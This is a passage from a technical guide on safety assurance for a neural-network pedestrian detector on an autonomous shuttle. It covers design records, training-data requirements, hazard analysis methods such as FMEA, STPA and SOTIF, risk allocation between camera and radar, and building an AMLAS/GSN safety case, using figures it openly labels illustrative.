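| Assumptions | People step out without looking. Parked vans hide some people until the shuttle is closer than 12 metres |
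| Rejected alternative | Radar only, at 8 km/h: the loop would take 15 minutes instead of 6 |
| Known limit | More misses for people lying down. The radar covers those in the path; nothing covers those beside it |

The shuttle needs 8 of the 12 metres to stop, and the other 4 give the detector 0.7 seconds to return its first box. The corrected entry also exposes two problems that the original hid: someone may step out from behind a van 6 metres away, and nothing covers a person lying beside the path. The hazard analysis has to deal with both.

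An assessor can test the wording with little effort by giving the entry and fifty pictures to two people who have never worked on the shuttle. If they disagree about which pictures require a box, the engineers who labelled the training data probably disagreed too.

### Training data as a partial specification

Since nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian, the training data supply part of the specification. Each labelled picture is in effect a small requirement that the network return a particular box for particular pixels. If the labellers drew no boxes round people on bicycles, the data exclude cyclists, even if DI-7 counts them as pedestrians. The data are still only a partial specification, because training also determines how the network behaves on pictures that nobody collected or labelled.

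*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues), which the FAA published in July 2026, provides figures that show the effect. The study uses existing neural networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle it is pointing from a camera picture. The networks' creators trained four of them on about 45,000 simulated pictures each: one on morning pictures, one on afternoon, one on overcast and one on night. They trained a fifth on all four sets.

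The afternoon network had an error of 3.3 on afternoon pictures and 68.9 on night pictures. The error is squared and combines both estimates, so only the comparison means much. Leaving night out of the data had the same effect as leaving it out of the requirements. Including night pictures helped but wasn't enough. They made up a quarter of the combined network's training pictures, but its error was still 15.7 at night, compared with between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions. An assessor who only checked that the dataset contained night pictures would have missed the high error at night.

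Engineers can write requirements for data as they do for code. In the runway study, one such requirement is that developers include altered copies of pictures to cover every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The requirement traces to the hazard of misleading steering data. But an assessor could hardly check it, because "every known variation" depends on who is asked. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave its quality outside their study.

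A requirement that an assessor can check by counting is better. For the shuttle, the applicant might promise at least 500 different people in each combination of three light levels, two road surfaces and four distances, with half of them away from crossings. That makes 24 combinations and at least 12,000 sightings (again, illustrative figures). Counting doesn't show whether the labels are right, so the assessor should have other people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

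The test data need a separate check. Paul and colleagues want the developers and the people who verify the finished network to use logically independent datasets, because developers who know the test pictures may produce a network that does well only on those pictures. For the shuttle, randomly splitting the pictures from one trip would put almost identical pictures in both sets, so the applicant should use pictures from different days or seasons for each set. The assessor should also check that pictures are processed the same way in training, in testing and on the road. The runway networks receive pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, and a small change in how the software shrinks them could make the test results irrelevant.

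These checks still don't establish that the data represent the ODD. Paul and colleagues list how to test this efficiently in complex conditions as an unanswered question.

### The Overarching Properties

An international working group has developed a more general way to connect intent, data and behaviour, and NASA and the FAA have been evaluating it as an alternative to the existing software standards. Instead of listing activities to carry out, it asks the applicant to show that the product has three Overarching Properties:

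- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour.
- **Innocuity:** if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The defining document is *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum. According to its abstract, it is not official guidance, and the working group may not agree on every detail.

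"Desired behaviour" is what the people with a stake in the system want, and "defined intended behaviour" is what the engineers wrote down. In the Tempe crash, the Uber software held back braking as its designers had specified, so it would have passed a test against the specification. The failure was one of Intent, because the defined intended behaviour differed from the desired behaviour.

The applicant supports each property with an argument made up of a claim and its premises, and each premise needs its own evidence. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a general guide to such arguments, and Paul and colleagues have adapted them to neural networks.

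The premises of the Intent argument are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the development data suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and that nobody uses the network outside the scope the stakeholders wanted. The argument covers data because what a network learns from them takes the place of detailed requirements.

The Correctness argument covers the training process, the separate test data and the verification results. The applicant must verify the network once after training and again on the hardware that will run it. Accuracy and robustness results, including a high average score, count as evidence only if a requirement depends on them.

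Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can pick out the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. The applicant lists every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm and writes a requirement to deal with each. Suppose some part of the network could still cause such harm. The way it does so would already be on the list, and a requirement would deal with it, which contradicts the supposition.

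The logic is valid, but the argument depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues admit in a footnote is hard to prove for real-world systems. A claim of Innocuity for a neural network is therefore only as credible as the hazard analysis.

### What the runway study demonstrated

Paul and colleagues, who work mainly at GE Aerospace, had tried these arguments on a level D function, whose failure would have only minor consequences. For the runway study they invented a harder case, a system assumed to be level A that steers an aircraft along the centreline after touchdown, possibly with no human able to override it.

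In the design, three cameras each feed a separate channel. Each channel has a filter that blocks pictures unlike the training data and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and angle. A flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The exercise exposed a gap in the earlier arguments. A network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary picture that the filter rightly lets through. The engineers would consider this acceptable, since no network is always right, but at level A it could contribute to a catastrophe. The channel can't detect the error because it has nothing to compare its answer with. Paul and colleagues therefore counted any network behaviour that can lead to a failure higher up in the system as a failure condition, even if the network is working as well as expected. They also revised the Innocuity argument so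 that requirements on other components can deal with such failures. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Working through a demanding case led to this improvement in the method, but the requirement itself is weak. If the three networks learned from the same data, they might all make the same error at dusk, and their matching wrong answers would trigger no announcement. This is hard to investigate with the dataset, because all its pictures come from a simulated camera on the right wing, on one simulated runway. Paul and colleagues offer the three channels only as a simple illustration.

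The study sets out premises and sample requirements without the evidence needed to complete the arguments, so it doesn't show that the arguments work or that the runway system is safe. Its open questions include how to define the unusual pictures that the filter should block, how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to detect failures in operation. In a notice at the front, the FAA says the document is not FAA policy.

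By the same reasoning, the shuttle has a weakness. The radar works on a different principle from the camera, so the two are less likely to fail together than three similar networks. But if the detector misses the child on the kerb, no other component is required to handle the failure, so the applicant can't claim Innocuity without adding a safeguard, such as a lower speed wherever the pavement runs close to the path.

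### Can design records explain a system?

So far the design record has served as a standard for judging the system, but Kroll makes the stronger claim that such records explain it. He considers it a category error to call software inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and had reasons to think it suitable. Even if nobody can follow the mechanism, an outsider can understand the system through its goals, design choices, inputs, outputs and results. Kroll thinks the design history gives a more robust understanding than a separate explanation for each output.

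His later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), applies this view to accountability. In it, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. This is broader than following a requirement into code, and closer to a definition Azarang quotes from a technical report, in which traceability is the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". A neural network's training data and architecture can meet that test because somebody chose them for reasons, but a single weight can't.

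Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, build on Kroll. They compare an algorithm to a chair, whose shape makes sense once one knows its maker wanted it to be stable and comfortable. "Design publicity" means publishing an algorithm's goal, how its makers turned that goal into something measurable, and the tests that show how far the algorithm achieves it. They prefer this to telling people which facts would have changed a decision about them. A rejected borrower may learn that a higher income would have secured the loan, but not why the lender should judge people by income. The borrower also cannot see patterns that emerge only over many decisions, such as a postcode standing in for race.

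They write about the fairness of decisions about people, but it would be just as useful for the shuttle's makers to publish how they turned their goal into a measure. The goal is to avoid hitting anyone, while training minimises a numerical error over boxes. If that error counts every missed box equally, missing a child at the kerb adds no more to it than missing an adult on a distant lawn. An assessor can find this in the design record without access to the weights.

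The main objection is that the network may not have learned what its designers intended. In Kroll's own example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, although good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. An honest and complete design record could still contain nothing about clothes. Kroll replies that proper validation should lead the makers to reject such a model, and he calls for measurement alongside design records. That seems right, but it concedes the objection, because it relies on measurement to find out what the model does when the record shows only what its makers wanted.

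The five runway networks had the same purpose and similar designs, yet their errors on night pictures ranged from 15.7 to 103.4. A statement of purpose would have been the same for all five. A description of the training data would have given an assessor reason to suspect the daytime networks, but only a test could show how large their errors were, or that the combined network also performed poorly at night.

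Kroll also claims that information about design decisions is always available, though he accepts that reviewers generally can't get it. Certification partly solves this problem, because the authority can withhold approval until the applicant hands over the records.

An assessor can then use the design intent as a set of predictions. According to DI-7, a crossing should make no difference to detection. To test this, the assessor can have the same people stand at the kerb beside a crossing and again 50 metres away, in the same light and at the same distance from the camera. If the detector misses them in, say, 2 of 1,000 pictures beside the crossing and 40 of 1,000 away from it, the network has probably learned to rely on the painted stripes or something else near them. The applicant then has to retrain it or restrict its use, however good the reasons in the record are.

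## Analysing hazards when failure causes cannot be traced

An analyst can assess the danger of the shuttle's network missing a child without knowing why it might do so. The network passes only boxes to the control software, so a fault inside it can hurt someone only through a wrong or missing box. The analyst can list these errors and trace how each would affect the brakes and the people on the road.

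Salay and colleagues defend this approach by distinguishing faults from failures. A learned component can have faults that no hand-written program has, such as errors in its training set. But such a fault can only make the component give an incorrect output for some input, and most ordinary software fails in the same way. They conclude that existing methods of failure analysis still apply. This seems right about which kinds of failure can occur, but it doesn't help predict when they will occur, because nobody can tell from a pedestrian detector's weights which pedestrians it will miss.

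### Listing the wrong outputs

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a technique that uses five guide words to prompt analysts for possible deviations. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, adapted the words to robots. For the shuttle's detector, they might produce this list:

| Guide word | Wrong output | Likely result |
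|---|---|---|
| Omission | No box for a person in the path | No braking unless the radar channel acts |
| Commission | A box where there is nobody | Hard braking; standing passengers may fall |
| Early | A box for someone who will be gone before the shuttle arrives | Needless slowing, harmless by itself |
| Late | The first box appears at 5 metres | Braking starts, but the shuttle needs 8 metres |
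| Value | A box half a metre too far to the left | The control software treats the person as outside the path |

The analyst then records the causes of each deviation, its effects and any existing protection. For an opaque component, the analyst may have to enter "unknown" under causes, but the other entries don't depend on that entry.

Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, used SHARD to analyse a learned system that recommends doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. One hazard was that the system would recommend a sharp change in dose. Jia derived safety requirements from the hazard analysis, modified the model, and compared its largest dose changes with those of clinicians. Engineers can measure these changes without knowing why the model recommended them.

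### Hazard and risk assessment

ISO 26262's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts from the whole vehicle. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, sets out the steps. Analysts define the function and its boundaries, identify malfunctions that could be dangerous in particular driving situations, and use severity, exposure and controllability ratings to set each hazard's integrity level. They then write a safety goal for each hazard whose risk is unacceptable.

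VDA notes that a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) doesn't require a detailed software architecture, and counts this as a limit on its use for software. For an opaque component it is also an advantage, because the analysis doesn't depend on how the detector works and would be the same if an employee with binoculars did the detecting.

The missed child at the kerb was rated at level D earlier, but false detections need a rating too. If hard braking could seriously injure a standing passenger, an assessor might give severity 2, exposure 4 and controllability 2, since passengers can hold a rail. The total of 8 gives level B. These ratings are illustrative. The safety goals for missed and false detections conflict because a detector set to miss fewer people will usually detect more people who aren't there. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe came from the same conflict. A HARA that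 rates both hazards at least requires the applicant to justify the balance.

The weakness of a HARA is that ISO 26262's definition of a hazard covers only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". A network that misses a crouching child is still running as trained, so an applicant could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues want a broader definition that includes harm from the way people and vehicles interact, such as when a driver stops paying attention because the assistance system seems more capable than it is. After months of watching the shuttle stop, people on the business park may start stepping out in front of it.

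### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, trace the effects up to the whole system, and score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. As an illustration, a frozen camera picture gets 10, 2 and 2, which gives 40. Its detection score is low because software can easily notice that the picture has stopped changing. A missed person gets 10, 4 and 9, which gives 360. The detection score matters most here, and it is high because the control software receives the same input when the network misses someone as when the road is empty.

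*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that a learned component fits easily into an FMEA. The paper reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. These categories are enough for setting priorities, but "unstable model" groups together nearly all the causes an engineer would want to distinguish. Testing a network produces an error rate, so the frequency score may be better founded than it is for hand-written software, for which VDA says reliable failure statistics are usually unavailable. The error rate on the road may differ from the one measured in testing.

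A newer version of FMEA looks for causes in the training process, which people can inspect, instead of in the weights. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) covers each stage of development and provides a template pre-filled with typical failures and remedies. At the labelling stage, for example, the shuttle's engineers might enter "labellers skip people on bicycles" and have a second person check a sample of the labels. But a network can still miss people even if the training process had no faults.

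In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) extended the method after using it on autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards in the whole system. They also rewrote the scoring criteria, because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning. Step Zero is a sensible addition, since the team can't score the severity of a labelling error until it knows how that error could harm someone. Schmitt and colleagues call the method proven, but they are judging their own work.

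FMEA is weak at finding hazards that arise when parts work properly but interact badly. VDA also warns that FMEA doesn't guarantee completeness, because it covers only the functions and states that the team knew about.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides it into five steps, which would go like this on the shuttle:

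1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured person, and one hazard is H1, the failure to brake for an object inside the stopping distance.
2. Draw the control structure. The control software commands the motor and brakes, and gets its information from the camera's boxes and the radar's distances.
3. Find unsafe control actions. A command can be missing when the system needs it, present when it isn't needed, badly timed or too strong, or given under the wrong conditions.
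4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

Analysing the "move off" command as well as "brake" identifies a hazard that isn't in the list of wrong boxes. The shuttle is waiting at a stop when a child gets off and crosses just in front of the bumper, below the camera's view and too close for the radar to measure. The camera correctly returns no box, the radar detects nothing, and the control software moves the shuttle off. Every component has worked as designed, and even a perfect detector would not prevent this, because the child isn't in the picture.

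Stefanakos and colleagues found hazards like this when they applied SHARD and STPA to a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many came from mismatched timing, premature actions or people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken components. The team responded with requirements that rely less on patients and staff acting at the right moment. The robot is still a research prototype, so nobody can yet tell how many hazards the analysis missed.

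*RL-STPA* cautions that STPA's steps need reinterpreting when the controller is a trained network. The shuttle mostly avoids this difficulty because its network only supplies information to hand-written control software. Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight system-level hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the deployed model can do.

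STPA may take less time than its reputation suggests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects; finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study concerned the reliability of online services, and the estimate relied on hindsight.

VDA lists as a strength of STPA that teams can use it when root causes are unknown. Because STPA doesn't depend on knowing those causes, teams can't use it to predict which people the network will miss, or how often.

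### A controlled comparison

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis (FTA), which starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart used each technique once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training per technique. The systems were a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

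| Mean result | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of software safety requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage of types of requirement | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.044. STPA took the longest, but its groups wrote slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups.

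"Recall" is a misleading name for what the experiment measured. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define it as the number of requirements found with one technique divided by the total found with all three. The mean recall values for the three techniques add up to exactly 1, so either no two techniques ever produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts duplicates. If it does, the figures show only that the STPA groups wrote longer lists. Coverage is more informative because it counts different types of requirement, and STPA's lead over FMEA in coverage is small.

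The experiment is also limited because each technique's averages come from only three group reports, most participants had little experience in safety analysis, and none of the systems used machine learning. The results give an assessor some reason to expect a longer and more varied list from STPA, but they don't justify accepting STPA alone for a learned component.

### Triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

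ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. An object detector that finds too few obstacles has what the standard calls a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. For a missed object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

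The team starts from the intended function and looks for scenarios in which it could behave unsafely. They assess the risk of each scenario, change the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high, and test the result. For the shuttle, the scenarios might include low sun, a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge, and someone carrying a large box.

ISO 21448 also covers scenarios that nobody has thought of. It sorts all scenarios into four groups by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the aim as finding unknown unsafe scenarios and then making them safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) follows this process for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that uses machine learning. Its developers check the known hazardous scenarios against the requirements,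 then explore for unknown ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the system is to meet a dangerous scenario that is still unknown.

That estimate has to come from statistical testing, and it depends on how often each condition occurs when there is someone to detect. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that triggering conditions and scenarios are generally not independent. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the detector misses 1 in 200 people in low sun and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Low sun occurs in 2% of operating hours but 10% of encounters, because people leave their offices as the sun gets low. The overall miss rate is then about 6 in 10,000, whereas a calculation based on operating hours would give about 2 in 10,000.

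The standard gives much less help with finding new triggering conditions. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that its list of factors is not exhaustive and that it provides no concrete method for discovering others. They propose a method that combines a statistical model of the known conditions with hypothesis tests. Experts examine the scenes it singles out and suggest what made them difficult, then the team adds those conditions to the model and tests again. The method still needs an expert who can recognise the cause in the picture. If the network relies on a texture that people don't notice, the experts may suggest the wrong condition, although explanation methods might offer clues.

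VDA adds that ISO 21448 doesn't rank or quantify risks and excludes ordinary technical faults. It therefore complements the other three methods.

### Dividing the risk between camera and radar

None of these methods determines how good the detector has to be. The applicant needs a target for the whole shuttle and a way of dividing it between the channels to work that out. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) addresses the similar problem in aviation of dividing assurance levels between a neural network and the components around it.

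Suppose the shuttle may fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path no more than 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or once in a million hours, and meets one such pedestrian an hour. It fails only if both channels miss the person, so:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × share that the camera misses × share *of those* that the radar also misses

If the radar misses 1 in 1,000 of the encounters that the camera misses, the camera is allowed to miss up to 1 in 1,000 of all encounters, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This is a modest requirement for the network. With ten encounters an hour, the camera would be allowed to miss only 1 in 10,000.

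The words "of those" are easy to overlook. An applicant may test the radar by itself, find that it misses 1 person in 1,000, and put that figure into the formula. The calculation is correct only if the radar works as well when the camera has failed as it does at other times. But wet snow can cover both sensors, a shared power supply can fail, or a shared processor can deliver both results late. DI-7 relies on the radar to detect people lying in the path, whom the camera often misses, but someone lying flat may also return only a weak radar echo.

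Suppose that shared causes raise the radar's figure to 1 in 20. The camera's allowance then falls to 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 encounter in 50,000, so the network can fail only one-fiftieth as often as before.

Testing the radar alone would hardly reveal this. If the camera misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and the radar misses 1 in 20 of those, the radar's overall miss rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.05 in 1,000. The assessor should ask for the encounters the camera missed and check what the radar did in each. Deliberate trials, such as spraying both sensors with dirty water, can also help by producing more of these cases.

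Common-cause analysis, which VDA describes as a separate method, looks for such links in the design. The team lists everything the channels share, including hardware, software libraries and development tools, and then asks questions such as what happens if a shared sensor delivers false data. VDA warns that the result is partly subjective if the documents don't record every dependency, and that a static analysis can miss causes that appear only while the system is running.

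Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal an error. But the recognisers could all make the same error, as could the runway system's three networks.

An applicant can make the same mistake within a single channel by treating successive pictures as independent. If the camera takes seven pictures of a person during an approach and the network misses the person in 1 in 10 pictures, independence would imply that it misses all seven only once in ten million approaches. But the pictures are almost identical, so a network that misses the person in one will probably miss them in the next. The applicant should instead count the approaches in which the network misses the person in every picture.

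### Turning the results into safety requirements

The analyses lead to the following requirements, again with illustrative figures.

| Safety requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| R2. The detector shall miss no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters with a person in the path | Risk allocation |
| R3. The radar channel shall miss no more than 1 in 20 of the encounters that the detector misses | Risk allocation |
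| R4. The two channels shall have separate power supplies, processors and sensor heating | Common-cause analysis |
| R5. If no new picture arrives for 0.2 seconds, the control software shall stop the shuttle | FMEA |
| R6. The shuttle shall not move off until a sensor that covers the area directly in front of the bumper reports it clear | STPA |
| R7. The shuttle shall not run on any stretch where the sun is within 15 degrees of the camera's line of sight | ISO 21448 |
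| R8. Maximum speed shall be 15 km/h beside parked vans and 8 km/h where the pavement is within 2 metres of the path | HARA and the design intent |

R2 and R3 depend on each other. The illustrative detector misses 1 in 10,000 people outside low sun, which is five times too many for R2. The applicant can either improve the network or reduce the causes of failure that the camera and radar share, until the radar misses only 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses. The second option would raise the camera's allowed miss rate to 1 in 10,000. It may also be easier to demonstrate, since showing a very low miss rate takes very many test encounters.

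R8 deals with people whom the detector misses at the kerb or can't detect in time. At 15 km/h the shuttle stops in 5 metres, so the radar channel can protect someone who steps out from behind a van 6 metres ahead. Even at 8 km/h, someone who steps out less than 2 metres ahead is still at risk, and the applicant has to record this risk and argue that it is acceptable.

### Incomplete lists and thin analyses

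No method can prove that the team has found every hazard. VDA states that identifying all risks is impossible and requires only that the analysis cover the most critical ones. Even a careful team can miss hazards because, as the National Academies' report explains, a system that operates in an open world will meet new kinds of objects inside its ODD. For example, an electric scooter with a new shape might appear in the business park the week after approval. Software that looks for unfamiliar objects can help, but it also makes errors, because a network may not have learned the feature that makes the object new.

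An assessor can estimate roughly how many hazards an analysis has missed by having a second team repeat it without seeing the first list. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For hazards, the estimate tends to be too low because engineers with similar training overlook similar things.

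A thin hazard analysis is easier to recognise than an incomplete one. One sign is that it lists only hazards caused by broken parts, such as a loose cable or a cracked lens, and none that occur while every part works. Another is that it covers people the system fails to detect but not late or misplaced bounding boxes. If the cause is always "AI error" and the remedy always "retrain the model", the team has probably not traced how the network's errors affect the brakes. An unaltered template suggests the same.

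An assessor should be suspicious of the numbers in a hazard analysis if they have no source, or if many risk scores fall just below the level that would require action. If the analysis multiplies two failure rates, the assessor should look for the common-cause analysis that justifies doing so.

The dates on a hazard analysis and the names of the people who did it are also useful evidence. Stefanakos and colleagues advise the design team to run a SHARD analysis as part of the design work. If the hazard analysis is dated after the design was finished and led to no changes, the applicant probably wrote it only to have one on file. A hazard list that didn't grow during months of road trials is equally suspicious. VDA recommends teams from several disciplines for most of these methods, and for the shuttle, at least one member should know the business park well enough to say where people actually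 cross.

A reviewer can quickly check a hazard analysis by looking in it for each known limit in the design record. For example, DI-7 records that nothing covers a person lying beside the path. If the hazard analysis doesn't mention that case, whoever wrote it either didn't read the design record or didn't want to address the limit.

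## Building the safety case and sizing the tests

The shuttle's applicant now has a design record, a hazard analysis and a list of safety requirements. R2, for example, allows the detector to miss up to 1 in 50,000 (2 × 10⁻⁵) encounters with people in the path. The applicant still has to show that the detector meets R2, and that meeting it helps make the shuttle acceptably safe. A safety case sets out both steps as an argument, so an assessor can dispute a particular step instead of forming a general impression of the file.

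### Claims, evidence and context

Many industries draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, such as "the detector meets R2". A *strategy* is the reasoning by which several smaller goals support a larger one. A *solution* is a piece of evidence, such as a test report, that supports a goal directly. *Context* is the conditions under which a claim holds, such as the ODD. Assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. A small diamond marks a goal that the applicant has not yet supported, so an assessor can find unfinished branches quickly.

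Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a related scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence, in which the argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. That rule often needs its own support. If the evidence is a test on 150,000 encounters and the claim is that the detector meets R2, the rule holds only if those encounters resemble the ones on the route. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call a supporting statement like this a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their outlines to save space, but say that a real case needs them. An assessor should ask for any that are missing, because a weak argument is easiest to overlook when nobody has written down why one step follows from another.

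Applicants rarely write a safety case from scratch. They can use argument patterns, which are ready-made diagrams with placeholders such as "{description of operational environment}". Patterns save work and spread good practice, but an applicant can fill in every placeholder even when the pattern doesn't suit the system.

Lee and colleagues consider older safety cases a poor model for AI, because developers discover much of what a model does only after training it. They are concerned mainly with generative and other frontier systems. The shuttle's detector has one narrow task and fixed weights, but the central evidence for it is still statistical.

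### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through them for a car's stop-sign detector. The method mainly covers components trained on labelled examples before entering service. Every stage produces evidence and a pattern for arguing from it, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

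In Stage 1, which sets the scope, the team allocates some of the whole system's safety requirements to the learned component, without yet choosing a metric. If a conventional component provides redundancy, the learned one may get an easier requirement, as the camera did because the radar reduced the risk. The stage produces a list of allocated requirements, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis identified these requirements correctly, so the assessor has to check that separately. The assessor also has to check the wording. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames (single pictures from the video) in which one is within 80 metres. If a detector found nineteen signs in every frame where they appeared but never found a twentieth, it could still meet this requirement, and the car would drive past the twentieth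 sign.

In stage 2 the team turns the allocated requirements into quantities it can measure on a model. These must cover performance and robustness, and include interpretability only if it has a clear link to safety. The stop-sign detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. It must keep that score as rain, fog, glare and other conditions vary. Expert reviewers or a simulation then check that a model meeting these requirements would also satisfy the ones from stage 1. An assessor should distrust a combined score, because fewer false detections can offset more missed signs. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. R2 avoids this problem by counting only missed signs, but false detections then need a separate limit.

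The team next writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then produces separate datasets for development, the developers' internal tests and verification. A log records where the data came from and how the team processed them. In the example the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that don't apply on British roads, and it adds synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain. Completeness soon becomes unmanageable, because the example lists six features, such as rain and glare, with three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations. An assessor should ask which combinations have no real pictures. Label quality also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

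Stage 4 produces the model, the internal test results and a log of the decisions made during training. If several candidate models meet the requirements, the team chooses the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. The assessor reads the log for the reasons behind such choices. For instance, the team in the example may start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the scenes are similar. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, so the assessor should ask for evidence of that similarity.

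Stage 5, verification, uses data that were not used in development. Paterson and colleagues want these data to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests. For example, a tool called DeepCert can establish how much simulated fog can be added to the verification pictures before the network misclassifies any of them. The assessor has to ask how the tool's fog scale corresponds to fog on a road. The stage produces verification results and a justification of the data. Because the pictures are deliberately difficult, the results don't measure the failure rate in ordinary service, so the applicant needs a separate, representative dataset to support a figure like R2.

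At stage 6 the team installs the model on the system's own computer. This may require storing the weights less precisely, which can make the model worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on that hardware. The team produces a log of deployment assumptions, the integration test results and arrangements for monitoring. An assessor should check that the tests ran on the hardware that will go into service and that somebody will report new problems to the people responsible for the hazard analysis. When doctors began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that it correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not listed.

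Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians. These cases show that people can carry out the process, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues still list choosing precise safety metrics as an open question. AMLAS shows where test results fit in the safety argument, but the applicant has to work out how large the test should be.

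### The shuttle's argument from hazard to test result

In GSN, the branch of the shuttle's safety case that deals with people in its path might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

- **Goal G1:** the risk that the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path is acceptable. *Context:* hazard H1, the fixed route and the ODD in the design record.
- **Strategy S1:** show that such failures occur no more than 10⁻⁶ times an hour, by dividing this target between the camera and the radar. *Assumption A1:* the shuttle meets one pedestrian in its path per hour. *Justification J1:* why the authority should accept 10⁻⁶.
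- **Goal G2, under S1:** the detector misses no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ of these encounters (R2). *Context:* network version 4.2 on the shuttle's own computer.
- **Goal G3, under S1:** the radar misses no more than 1 in 20 of the encounters that the detector misses (R3).
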